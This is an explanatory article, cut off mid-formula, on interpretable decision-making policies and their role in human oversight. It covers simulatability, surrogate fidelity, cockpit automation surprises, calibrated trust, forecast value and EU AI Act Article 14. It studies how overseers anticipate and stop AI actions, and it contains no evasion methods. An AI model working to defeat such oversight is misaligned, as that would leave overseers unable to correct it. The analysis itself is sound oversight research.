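# Why interpretable policies matter for human oversight of sequential decision-making AI

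## Policies, overseers and what it means for a policy to be interpretable

Sequential decision-making means choosing a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Examples include driving a car and responding to an intrusion in a computer network. An AI system that does this follows a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation the system encounters. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell by reading its parameters what it will do. An *interpretable policy* is one that a person can read and use to work out which action it gives, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree.

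Interest in interpretable policies comes largely from the need for human oversight. An *overseer* is a person who may approve, change or stop the system's actions. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that people who do not understand how a system works will find it hard to step in when they need to. Most of the research belongs to the field of explainable reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, and the explainable branch tries to make the resulting behaviour understandable. This branch has grown quickly. Saulières (2026), in a separate survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers.

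### The decision problem, with a cart and a pole

A standard small example is the cart-pole task, in which a system pushes a cart along a track to keep the pole standing on it from tipping over to the left or right. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents a version in which the system receives four numbers at every step: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. The system then pushes left or right with a fixed force and earns one point. An attempt, called an episode, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or 500 steps have passed.

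Researchers write such a problem down as a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, here all the combinations of the four numbers;
- a set of actions $A$, here left and right;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, which in cart-pole is simple mechanics;
- a reward function $R$, here one point per step;
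- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to predicting the future. The state includes the velocities because a still photograph would show the pole's angle but not whether the pole was falling or on its way back up.

A policy, written $\pi$, maps states to actions. It may give one action for each state, $\pi(s) = a$, or a probability for each action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The *return* is the total reward that the policy collects over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

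$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the return in cart-pole is the number of steps the attempt lasts, up to 500. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a point earned a hundred steps from now counts for about 37 percent of a point earned now.

The *Q-function* gives the return to expect from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards:

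$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,\right]$$

A *critical state* is one where a single wrong action loses much or all of the later reward. Suppose the pole leans far to the right with 400 steps still to go, and only a push to the right can keep it from falling. For a good policy, and without discounting, $Q$ is close to 400 for "right" and close to 1 for "left". When the pole is upright and nearly still, the two values hardly differ, because the next push can correct a bad one.

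A readable policy for this task can be very short, such as "push the cart toward the side to which the pole is tipping". Policies of roughly this kind can perform well. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained decision trees with at most 16 leaves (end points that each specify an action). On cart-pole, their method reached an average return of 493.75, compared with 492.62 for a neural network trained with a standard algorithm. But cart-pole is easy, and in a variant where the cart must first swing the pole up, the best tree method averaged 444 and the best network 599.

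### What changes when decisions come in sequence

A single prediction can be checked on its own. If a model labels a patient as high-risk for diabetes, a doctor can compare the label with the patient's record, and a wrong label doesn't affect the next patient's record. A policy is harder to check this way because its actions affect the inputs it receives later.

One consequence is that a problem can build up before it affects the result. The cart can drift slowly toward the end of the track while the pole stays upright. Every push earns its point until the cart leaves the track and the attempt ends. An overseer who judged each push by its immediate result would have approved all of them.

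Errors also compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered a learner that copies an expert over $T$ steps and picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. If one mistake did not lead to others, the learner would make about $T\epsilon$ mistakes. But a single mistake can take it to states the expert never visited, where it has no training and may choose wrongly on every remaining step. Since that first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and affect up to $T$ steps afterwards, the expected number of mistakes can reach $T^2\epsilon$. For a hundred steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 expected mistakes instead of 0.1. This is a worst case, but some problems come close to it.

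How much damage a mistake causes depends on whether recovery is possible. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches by its own actions, the extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant, but otherwise it can be as large as $T$, in which case the bound again grows quadratically in $T$. The theorem is about imitation, not oversight, but the expert who takes over is a reasonable stand-in for an overseer who can intervene. Such an overseer can step in just after a mistake when $u$ is small, but has to act before it when $u$ is large, because some actions cannot be undone. A car on a road, for example, cannot be reset after a mistake the way a simulator resets the pole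 after a fall.

The boundary between predicting and acting is less firm than this contrast suggests, because a predictor becomes part of a sequential problem as soon as people act on its output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. In the training data they did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, these patients would get less care and the prediction would stop being true.

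### Explainable and predictable

Researchers use "interpretable" for two different properties. *Explainability* is the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. *Predictability* is the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) takes both definitions from earlier authors and counts a model as interpretable if it has either property.

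Being able to predict a policy's actions is different from understanding why it takes them. Someone who has watched a cart for an hour may predict its pushes well without knowing what produces them. A person who is told afterward that the system pushed right because the pole was leaning right may understand this explanation and still guess the next push wrong, because the real rule also depends on the cart's position. The explanation may also be false. Milani and colleagues warn that explanations written to sound plausible, rather than drawn from the system's actual decision process, can raise people's trust without giving them any grounds for it.

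Both properties are useful to an overseer. Predicting an action gives the overseer time to prevent it, while understanding its cause helps in judging whether the action is a mistake and what to change. But showing that a policy has one property does not show that it has the other, and the literature is not careful to distinguish them. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers declared models interpretable without saying what they meant. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) still found no clear definition of interpretability for policies and no agreed measure, so any claim that a policy is interpretable depends on the definition its author chose.

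### Simulatability

Lipton's *simulatability* is the most concrete definition of interpretability available. In the strict form, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the output. For a policy, simulatability is how easily a person can work out the action by hand from the situation and the policy.

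Lipton noticed that "simulatable" can mean two things, because the size of a model and the work needed for one output may grow at very different rates. A balanced decision tree with 16 leaves contains 15 yes-or-no tests and uses four of them for any one decision. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests but uses only ten per decision. Anyone can follow the larger tree to its action in a given state, but hardly anyone could read all of it and say whether it ever drives the cart off the track. So a policy may be simulatable for one decision but not as a whole, and which of these matters depends on whether the overseer is judging the next action or deciding whether to let the system run at all.

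No model is interpretable just because of its type. Lipton says this of linear models, rule lists and decision trees, and adds that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Ringer and Tokic (2026) likewise write in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that trees extracted from trained networks are explicit and executable, but often too large for people to understand reliably.

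Kohler and colleagues turned Lipton's two meanings into measurements that need no human subjects. For a single decision, they measure how long a computer takes to produce the action, and for the whole policy, they measure its size in bytes. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrite every policy as step-by-step code, without library calls that would hide the arithmetic. With this rewriting, the measures led to conclusions similar to those of studies with human readers. Without it, policies of the same type scored almost alike even when one had many times the parameters of another, which contradicts those studies. Using the rewritten policies, they also found that no type of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

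A policy's running time on a processor does not measure whether a reader understands what its numbers mean. One of the rewritten policies drives an underpowered car up a hill. It scores one of its three actions as 0.969 times the car's position, minus 30.83 times its velocity, plus 0.575. This score is easy to compute by hand, but few people could explain why the rule is sensible. Lipton has a separate term, *decomposability*, for the property that each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself.

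Researchers have also tested interpretability with people. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), participants saw selected moments from Atari games next to a readable policy and had to infer by hand which action the policy would give. In a separate task, they rated on a five-point scale how far they trusted the players in pairs of game clips. Separating the tasks was sensible, since a person can trust a policy without being able to work out any of its actions.

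Many authors now use "simulatability" more broadly. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Under Lipton's definition, the reader has the policy itself and can always work out the right action through careful arithmetic. A reader who has only an explanation must guess at whatever it omits. "Prediction from explanations" would be a plainer name for this broader sense.

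### What the overseer reads

An "interpretable account of a policy" can mean three quite different things. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) drew these distinctions for machine learning in general in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, and used cart-pole as one of their test cases.

The object a person interprets may be the policy that acts. If a 16-leaf decision tree pushes the cart, a person who reads the tree sees the actual cause of every push. The usual objection, which Bastani and colleagues share, is that a simple model often performs worse.

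It may instead be a *surrogate policy*, a simpler policy fitted to imitate the *original policy*, which goes on doing the acting. Everything then depends on *fidelity*, the share of situations in which the two choose the same action. For a surrogate $\hat{\pi}$ tested on $n$ states, that is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. On a hill-climbing car task, the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted agreed with the original controller in 81.3 percent of test states. A person who read that tree perfectly would have expected the wrong action in almost one state out of five. Milani and colleagues make the general point that such an explanation remains an account of the approximation, not of the original policy.

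The object may instead explain only one action, for instance with a sentence or an image that highlights the parts of the screen that influenced the choice. Researchers call this a *local* explanation, as opposed to a *global* one that covers the whole policy. The drawback is that the reader has to check a new explanation for every decision, and even a thousand of them do not provide a general rule for how the policy behaves.

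Saulières counted 54 works on policies that are readable in themselves and 34 on surrogates. But 20 of the 54 concern policies built in layers, and in several of those, readability was a by-product of trying to improve performance.

### Where the overseer stands

What a person needs to know about a policy also depends on their role in the process. Mern and colleagues designed their method with two arrangements in mind.

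In one form of oversight, the overseer approves actions before the system takes them. The system waits for approval, so the overseer has as much time as the task allows. Approving each action is impractical in fast tasks, such as controlling a cart that needs several pushes a second. In those tasks, the overseer can at most approve a plan or the policy as a whole.

In the other, the system only recommends actions and a person carries them out. Mern and colleagues give the example of a security system that advises a human analyst on how to respond to a cyber attack. The analyst can refuse any step, but risks taking one, such as disconnecting a server, without knowing that the system's later recommendations depend on it. Mern and colleagues therefore want people to see the extended course of action before they commit to it.

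In a third arrangement, the system acts by itself while the overseer watches and can stop it. If the overseer does nothing, that counts as consent. The overseer must notice trouble and react between the first visible sign and the harmful action, which may be a short time. Stopping must also be safe, and sometimes it isn't. For example, a cart that is balancing a pole will drop it if the system stops pushing the cart.

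In each arrangement the overseer has to decide when to rely on the system and when to doubt it. *Calibrated trust* means relying on the system heavily where it performs well and little where it does not. Lipton observes that an overall success rate is not enough to decide this, because it also matters which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control makes outcomes no worse if the model fails only where people would fail too, but human supervision may always be worth having if the model fails on cases that people find easy.

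Researchers have taken four approaches to policies that overseers cannot read. The most direct is to train a readable policy and use it to choose the system's actions. The second is to keep the original policy and give the overseer a surrogate to study, often a decision tree extracted from that policy. The third is to give the overseer a *plan preview*, which shows the actions or outcomes likely to follow from the present situation but not the rule behind them. The fourth is to oversee the system from outside, without reading its policy.

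## The argument that an overseer must be able to anticipate the system's actions

All four approaches rest on the idea that an overseer needs to know what a system is about to do, because knowing what it is doing now may come too late. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An intervention prevents harm only if it takes effect while the harm is still avoidable.
2. People need time to notice a problem, judge it and act.
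3. A harmful sequence may consist of steps that each look harmless, so watching the current step may give no warning.
4. To prevent such harm, an overseer therefore needs a forecast of the sequence.

An inequality makes the timing exact. Let $t_w$ be the moment of the first warning, $d$ the time the overseer needs to notice, judge and act, and $t_u$ the moment after which the harm is unavoidable. The intervention works only if

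$$t_w + d \le t_u$$

Suppose an analyst needs 60 seconds to understand and cancel a security system's response to an intrusion, but the first visible sign of trouble comes only 20 seconds before the damage is irreversible. A forecast would have to warn the analyst at least 40 seconds before that sign appears. Slowing the system down or making its actions reversible would also help, since either would give the analyst more time before the damage becomes irreversible.

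### Why watching is not enough

The evidence that people need time comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked mainly at industrial plants where a computer handled normal running and a human operator took over when something went wrong. On manually controlled plants, operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have this time and must act on very little information. Manual skills also fade without practice, so the operator may be clumsy just when the process needs unusual handling.

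Constant watching does not solve the problem, because people cannot keep it up. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators log the readings does not help much either, since they can copy down a number without taking it in.

Bainbridge also saw a limit to how much forecasts can help a human overseer. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

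### Surprises in the cockpit

Airline cockpits supply the best-known evidence that a system's current step can look fine even when it is leading to a problem. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) draw on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. They describe *automation surprises*, in which the system flying the aircraft does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Typically, this happens because the system switches by itself from one mode of flying to another while the crew believe the old mode is still active.

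Although the displays showed the active mode, crews generally discovered such a misunderstanding only when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then it may be too late to recover, as Woods and Sarter note it was in some accidents.

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when a system acts without having just been instructed to, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A neural-network policy that acts on its own easily meets all three conditions.

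The same paper describes "going sour" accidents, a term from research on operating rooms. A seemingly minor event starts a situation from which the crew could still recover, but a series of small misjudgements, omissions and misunderstandings between people and machines turns it into a serious incident. Investigators who know the outcome find it hard to believe that nobody worked out what was happening, since all the necessary data was available at the time.

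Competent automation can weaken the warning signs. If ice builds up unevenly and one wing loses lift, the autopilot corrects for it and keeps the aircraft level. The crew may notice nothing until the autopilot can no longer compensate, and then they take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Bainbridge found the same problem in industrial plants, where automatic control hid a developing failure until it was too large to control. An overseer who judges a policy only by its visible results will therefore get the least warning from one that is good at compensating.

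There is good evidence that a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how often it would happen in a new system. Woods and Sarter give no rates, and they say that most breakdowns between crew and automation had no significant consequences. Accidents of the "going sour" kind were relatively rare, partly because experienced crews usually interrupted the sequence.

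### Projection

Human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's theory of *situation awareness* describes what the surprised crews lacked. The theory has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop in the near future. A pilot might read the altitude correctly and understand which mode the autopilot is in, but fail at projection by not realising that the aircraft will not level off where it should in that mode.

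In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) applied the three levels to explanations of an AI system's policy, then tested such explanations on people. In their version, perception concerns the current state of the world, comprehension concerns how the system makes its decisions, and projection means being able to predict its future behaviour.

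Most cockpit displays showed only the current configuration, and Woods and Sarter called for ones that directly show what should happen next and when. Their model was the moving map, which lets a pilot see at a glance where the aircraft is heading. They distinguished data that is merely present on a screen from data whose meaning a busy person can easily extract. Ease matters because demands on the crew's attention rise with the seriousness of the trouble, so a forecast that takes a minute to study is least useful in an emergency.

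### How a forecast is meant to produce calibrated trust

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See argue that trust guides people's decisions to rely on automation when it is too complex to understand completely. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trusting a system more than its capabilities warrant leads to misuse, and trusting it less leads to disuse. As an example of misuse, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators, some of whom rejected automatic controllers and so gave up some of the benefit.

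Appropriate trust must match the system's capability on average. It also needs what Lee and See call *resolution*, meaning that large differences in capability produce similarly large differences in trust. Finally, it needs *specificity*, so that a person can trust a driving system to stay in its lane but not to overtake, or to drive on a dry road but not in snow. An overseer whose trust is right on average but not specific would still intervene at the wrong times.

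Forecasts could help overseers judge when to trust the system. Before the system acts, a forecast that its plan will lead to problems gives the overseer a reason to distrust that plan without distrusting the system in general. Afterwards, the overseer can compare the forecast with what happened and learn in which situations the system does well. Without forecasts, people learn mainly from visible failures, which are too rare in a good system to teach them much.

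Lee and See divide the information people base trust on into three kinds: *performance* (what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it is), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why its designers built it). A forecast gives information about performance, while a readable policy gives information about process. Either can support trust, and people use each to make inferences about the other.

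However, the link between forecasts and good calibration is weaker than it looks. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. Relying on a machine with a known, constant error can be sensible, because a person can correct for it. But the finding also means that a system may gain trust by being more predictable without being any better. The form of the display matters too, since pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A forecast can also share the faults of the system it describes. For example, a forecast computed from the *Royal Majesty*'s faulty navigation data would have wrongly shown the ship on course.

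Mern and colleagues write that such a forecast can enhance the operator's trust. Lee and See advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". By that standard, a forecast of a bad plan succeeds when it makes the operator trust the plan less.

### What a forecast is worth: an illustration

A hypothetical example shows how much the quality of a forecast matters. In it, 2 percent of the plans a system proposes are harmful. A harmful plan that runs to its end causes a loss of 100. Stopping any plan causes a loss of 5, and stopping a harmful one always prevents the harm.

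Without a forecast, the overseer has to treat all plans alike. Stopping every plan gives an average loss of 5, and letting every plan run gives an average loss of $0.02 \times 100 = 2$, so the overseer never intervenes. With a perfect forecast, the overseer stops only the harmful plans, and the average loss falls to $0.02 \times 5 = 0.1$.

Now suppose that the forecast flags 70 percent of harmful plans and 10 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 20 are harmful and 980 are not. The forecast flags 14 of the harmful plans and 98 of the harmless ones. Stopping all 112 costs 560, and the six harmful plans that the forecast missed cost 600. The total is 1,160, or 1.16 per plan. In general, if $p$ is the share of harmful plans, $H$ the cost of harm, $C$ the cost of stopping, $h$ the share of harmful plans flagged and $f$ the share of harmless plans flagged, an overseer who stops every flagged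 plan loses on average

$$L = p(1-h)H + \left[\,ph + (1-p)f\,\right]C$$

If the false-alarm rate $f$ rises to 30 percent, the forecast flags 294 harmless plans and the same 14 harmful ones. Only 14 of the 308 flagged plans, or about 4.5 percent, are then harmful. The expected loss is about 4.5 from letting a flagged plan run and 5 from stopping it, so the overseer does better to ignore the flag. The forecast then has no value, even though a flagged plan is still more than twice as likely to be harmful as an average one.

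| Forecast | Best response | Average loss per plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | Let every plan run | 2.00 |
| Perfect | Stop the harmful plans | 0.10 |
| Flags 70% of harmful and 10% of harmless plans | Stop flagged plans | 1.16 |
| Flags 70% of harmful and 30% of harmless plans | Ignore the flags | 2.00 |

With these values of $C$ and $H$, a flag justifies stopping only if it raises the probability of harm above $C/H$, or 5 percent. The forecast stops being useful once the false-alarm rate reaches about 27 percent. Woods and Sarter listed excessive false alarms among the known mistakes in designing cockpit feedback.

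Here, calibrated trust means choosing the right response to the flags. An overseer who trusts the poor forecast and stops every flagged plan loses 2.14 on average, more than with no forecast. An overseer who distrusts the better forecast and ignores it loses 2, rather than the 1.16 they would lose by using it.

The example also leaves out time and effort. If half of the correct flags in the 1.16 case came too late for stopping to help, the average loss would rise to 1.86. If the effort of checking the forecast added 0.84 to the loss on each plan, the gain would disappear. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

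### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Human oversight is also a legal requirement in the European Union's AI Act, for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

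- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

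These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Annex III duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but a recent amendment postponed them.

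*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* describes a debate from when the Act was still a proposal. Some commentators argued that developers would have to replace black-box models with transparent ones, and others that explanation techniques might be enough. The adopted wording of Article 14 requires that people can interpret the system's *output*, but does not require a readable policy. Article 13, on transparency, is similar. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the system's operation must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use the system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) states that the Act "mandates explainability" for high-risk systems, which is stronger than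 the wording of either article.

The Act's preamble comes closer to that reading in *Recital 72* (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu), which calls for designs that let deployers understand how the system works. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, and a general understanding of how a system works is much less than being able to follow its policy to each action.

"Output" is also an awkward word for sequential systems. A person can examine a credit score by itself, but a policy's output is its current action, which an overseer may interpret correctly without knowing what comes next. The duties in Article 14 are hard to fulfil in practice without some anticipation, although the article does not mention forecasts. An overseer needs some expectation of how the system will behave to recognise "unexpected performance", and can bring the system to a halt in a safe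 state only before it reaches one where halting is dangerous.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring a person who can intervene in a running system without taking part in every decision. Under this interpretation, a person who merely rubber-stamps every output does not provide effective oversight. The interpretation also makes it more important that the overseer can anticipate the system's actions, because a system that does not wait for approval keeps acting while the overseer thinks.

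No settled test shows whether an oversight arrangement is good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check. An auditor could use a checklist, asking for example whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. Or researchers could have people monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect problems and intervene correctly. The checklist is cheap, but a system could pass it even if its overseer never knew when to press the button. The experiment tests that ability directly, but it is expensive and its results may not carry over to other settings. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

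### A readable policy or predictable behaviour?

The argument's premises concern what will happen and when, and don't depend on how the overseer comes to know it. In the numerical example, the flags are equally valuable whether they come from a person reading a decision tree, from a simulation or from a statistical alarm, provided that the error rates, timing and costs are the same. The argument therefore supports predictable behaviour, and supports an interpretable policy only as one possible way to achieve it. Mern and colleagues similarly write that for control tasks "often only predictions of future behavior are useful".

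A readable policy is not sufficient for a forecast either, because the future depends on the environment as well as on the policy. Starting from state $s_0$, the probability of a particular course of actions and states over $h$ steps is

$$P(a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_h \mid s_0) = \prod_{t=0}^{h-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A person who can read the policy knows $\pi$. To predict the system's later actions, they also need to know $T$ (how the environment responds) and work through the steps one after another. The rule "push the cart toward the side to which the pole is tipping" is easy to apply, but few people could tell from it where the cart will be 200 steps later. In the cockpit research, autoflight systems surprised pilots because there were many modes with complicated transitions between them, and training time was short. This happened even though engineers had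 written the systems' logic explicitly, and some designers told Woods and Sarter that it was "logical to us".

Some oversight tasks do require more than a forecast from the present state, which covers only what is likely to follow from that state. Someone deciding whether to allow a policy to run at all needs to know what it would do in situations that have not come up. Paleja and colleagues included this under projection, asking participants what the system would do if its inputs were different and which inputs would lead it to take a preferred action. An overseer who can read the policy can answer such questions directly. Extensive simulation can also provide many of the answers, but only for situations that someone thought to simulate.

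An overseer may also need to find out why a forecast looks wrong and what to change. Bainbridge argued that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods, criteria and a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point of disagreement. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be preferable to a more capable one that people cannot learn to trust appropriately.

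But forecasts and readable policies only help an overseer who can recognise a harmful plan, so the argument needs this ability as a further premise. Bainbridge doubted that the premise holds in general. She asked how a human monitor is to know which decisions to accept if a computer makes them because human judgement is not good enough for the task. Some researchers go further and argue that people cannot even predict the actions of a system more capable than themselves. Bainbridge's difficulty would remain even with a perfect forecast. An analyst may know that the security system will disconnect a particular server in two minutes, and understand the rule that leads to it, but still be unable to tell whether that is a mistake.

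## Making the policy that acts readable from the start

The most direct way to help an overseer anticipate a system's actions is to train a policy that people can read and have it choose the actions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for this approach. The paper is about models used in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, but its argument also applies to policies. If a simpler model used to explain a neural network always gives the same output as the network, it could replace the network. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and the reader usually cannot tell which.

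When a system acts on a readable policy, such as a decision tree, the explanation cannot differ from the behaviour, and people can correct that behaviour by editing a leaf. Editing a surrogate tree would change only the explanation, because a separate policy chooses the actions.

Rudin's argument applies to explanations that claim to cover a whole model. A plan preview, such as a forecast that a security system will disconnect a certain server in two minutes, can be correct even though it leaves out almost everything about the policy. The argument is therefore stronger against surrogates than against plan previews.

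It also does not settle whether a good readable policy exists for a given task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Building an interpretable policy takes some ingenuity because the usual training method does not work directly on readable policies.

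That method is gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect performance, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that helps. A decision tree provides almost no useful information for this calculation. If a tree pushes the cart right whenever the pole leans more than 2 degrees, raising the threshold to 2.01 degrees changes no action in nearly all states and reverses it in a few. The choice of which number to test cannot change gradually. Researchers have found several ways around this.

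### Computing the best small tree

If every state, reward and transition probability is known, a computer can search for the best decision tree of a given size. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, wrote this search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve these programs.

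The central unknown is $x_{s,a}$, which counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions discounted. The program maximises total reward:

$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,R(s,a)$$

subject, for every state $s$, to

$$\sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} T(s \mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The equation requires the system to leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere.

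On their own, these formulas give the best policy of any form, however complicated. Vos and Verwer add yes-or-no unknowns that describe a tree. Each decision node tests one feature against one threshold, and each leaf gives one action. The tests send every state to a single leaf, which fixes $\pi_{s,a}$ at 1 for that leaf's action and 0 for all others. One more inequality connects the tree to the counts:

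$$x_{s,a} \le \frac{\pi_{s,a}}{1-\gamma}$$

If the tree does not give action $a$ in state $s$, the count must be zero. Otherwise the inequality has no effect, since even a system that stayed in one state forever would reach a count of only $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

While the solver runs, it finds better trees and lowers its upper bound on how well any tree of that size could perform. When the best tree found reaches that bound, it is provably optimal for its size. Vos and Verwer tested this on 13 small problems with trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests and eight leaves. In eight of them, the tree performed close to the best policy of any form. The solver proved its tree optimal in seven within the two-hour limit. A grid with 16 states took two seconds, but noughts and crosses, with 2,424 states, was still far from solved after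 two hours. The method can't handle cart-pole unless someone first divides its continuous measurements into a finite list of states.

The method did much better than imitation on a slippery 12-by-12 grid with holes in the ice. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, its tree scored 0.68. VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate an expert policy, scored 0.19. The expert often walked through the right side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's few leaves to copy the expert's moves there. But an agent following the small tree never reached that side, and the tree had too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left.

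### Making a standard learner produce a tree

In most tasks nobody has a complete table of transition probabilities, so the system must learn by trial and error. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, changed the task so that a neural network trained on it ends up representing a decision tree. In cart-pole, the changed task works like this:

1. At the start of each step, the network receives only a range for each of the four measurements, and at first each range covers every possible value.
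2. The network can ask whether a measurement lies above or below some value, for example whether the pole leans left or right. The answer narrows the range, and each question costs a small penalty.
3. At any point the network can stop asking and push the cart. The cart moves, and the ranges return to their full width.

The network's choice depends only on the ranges, so the same answers always lead to the same next question or push, as in a decision tree. A short program writes the tree down by giving the network the full ranges, recording its question, and repeating this for both possible answers until every branch ends in a push. The tree reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, so the network is no longer needed.

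Topin and colleagues also had to change how the learner estimates future reward. The ranges reset after every push, so the usual estimate would be based on a next state that contains no information. They added a second estimator that uses the true measurements during training but has no part in choosing actions.

With trees of depth 2, their method averaged between 198.7 and 200 points on a version of cart-pole that ends after 200 steps. A second task was driving on a three-lane road with potholes in two lanes, where the safe lane gave 10 percent less reward. One version of the method produced trees with an average depth of about one and scored 45.4 points out of a possible 50, roughly what a driver would get by staying in the safe lane. Shallow VIPER trees, trained to imitate an expert that dodged the potholes, scored lower. As on the ice, the best small policy followed a different strategy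 from the best large one, so copying the large policy more carefully would not reveal it.

This makes learning harder, because the network must learn which queries to make as well as which actions to take. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) argues that this restricts the method to very simple tasks.

### Training the tree by gradient descent

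Marton and colleagues' own method, SYMPOL, applies gradient descent to the tree itself. It writes each test as a smooth S-shaped curve followed by rounding:

$$\text{test}(s) = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-\tau)}}\right)$$

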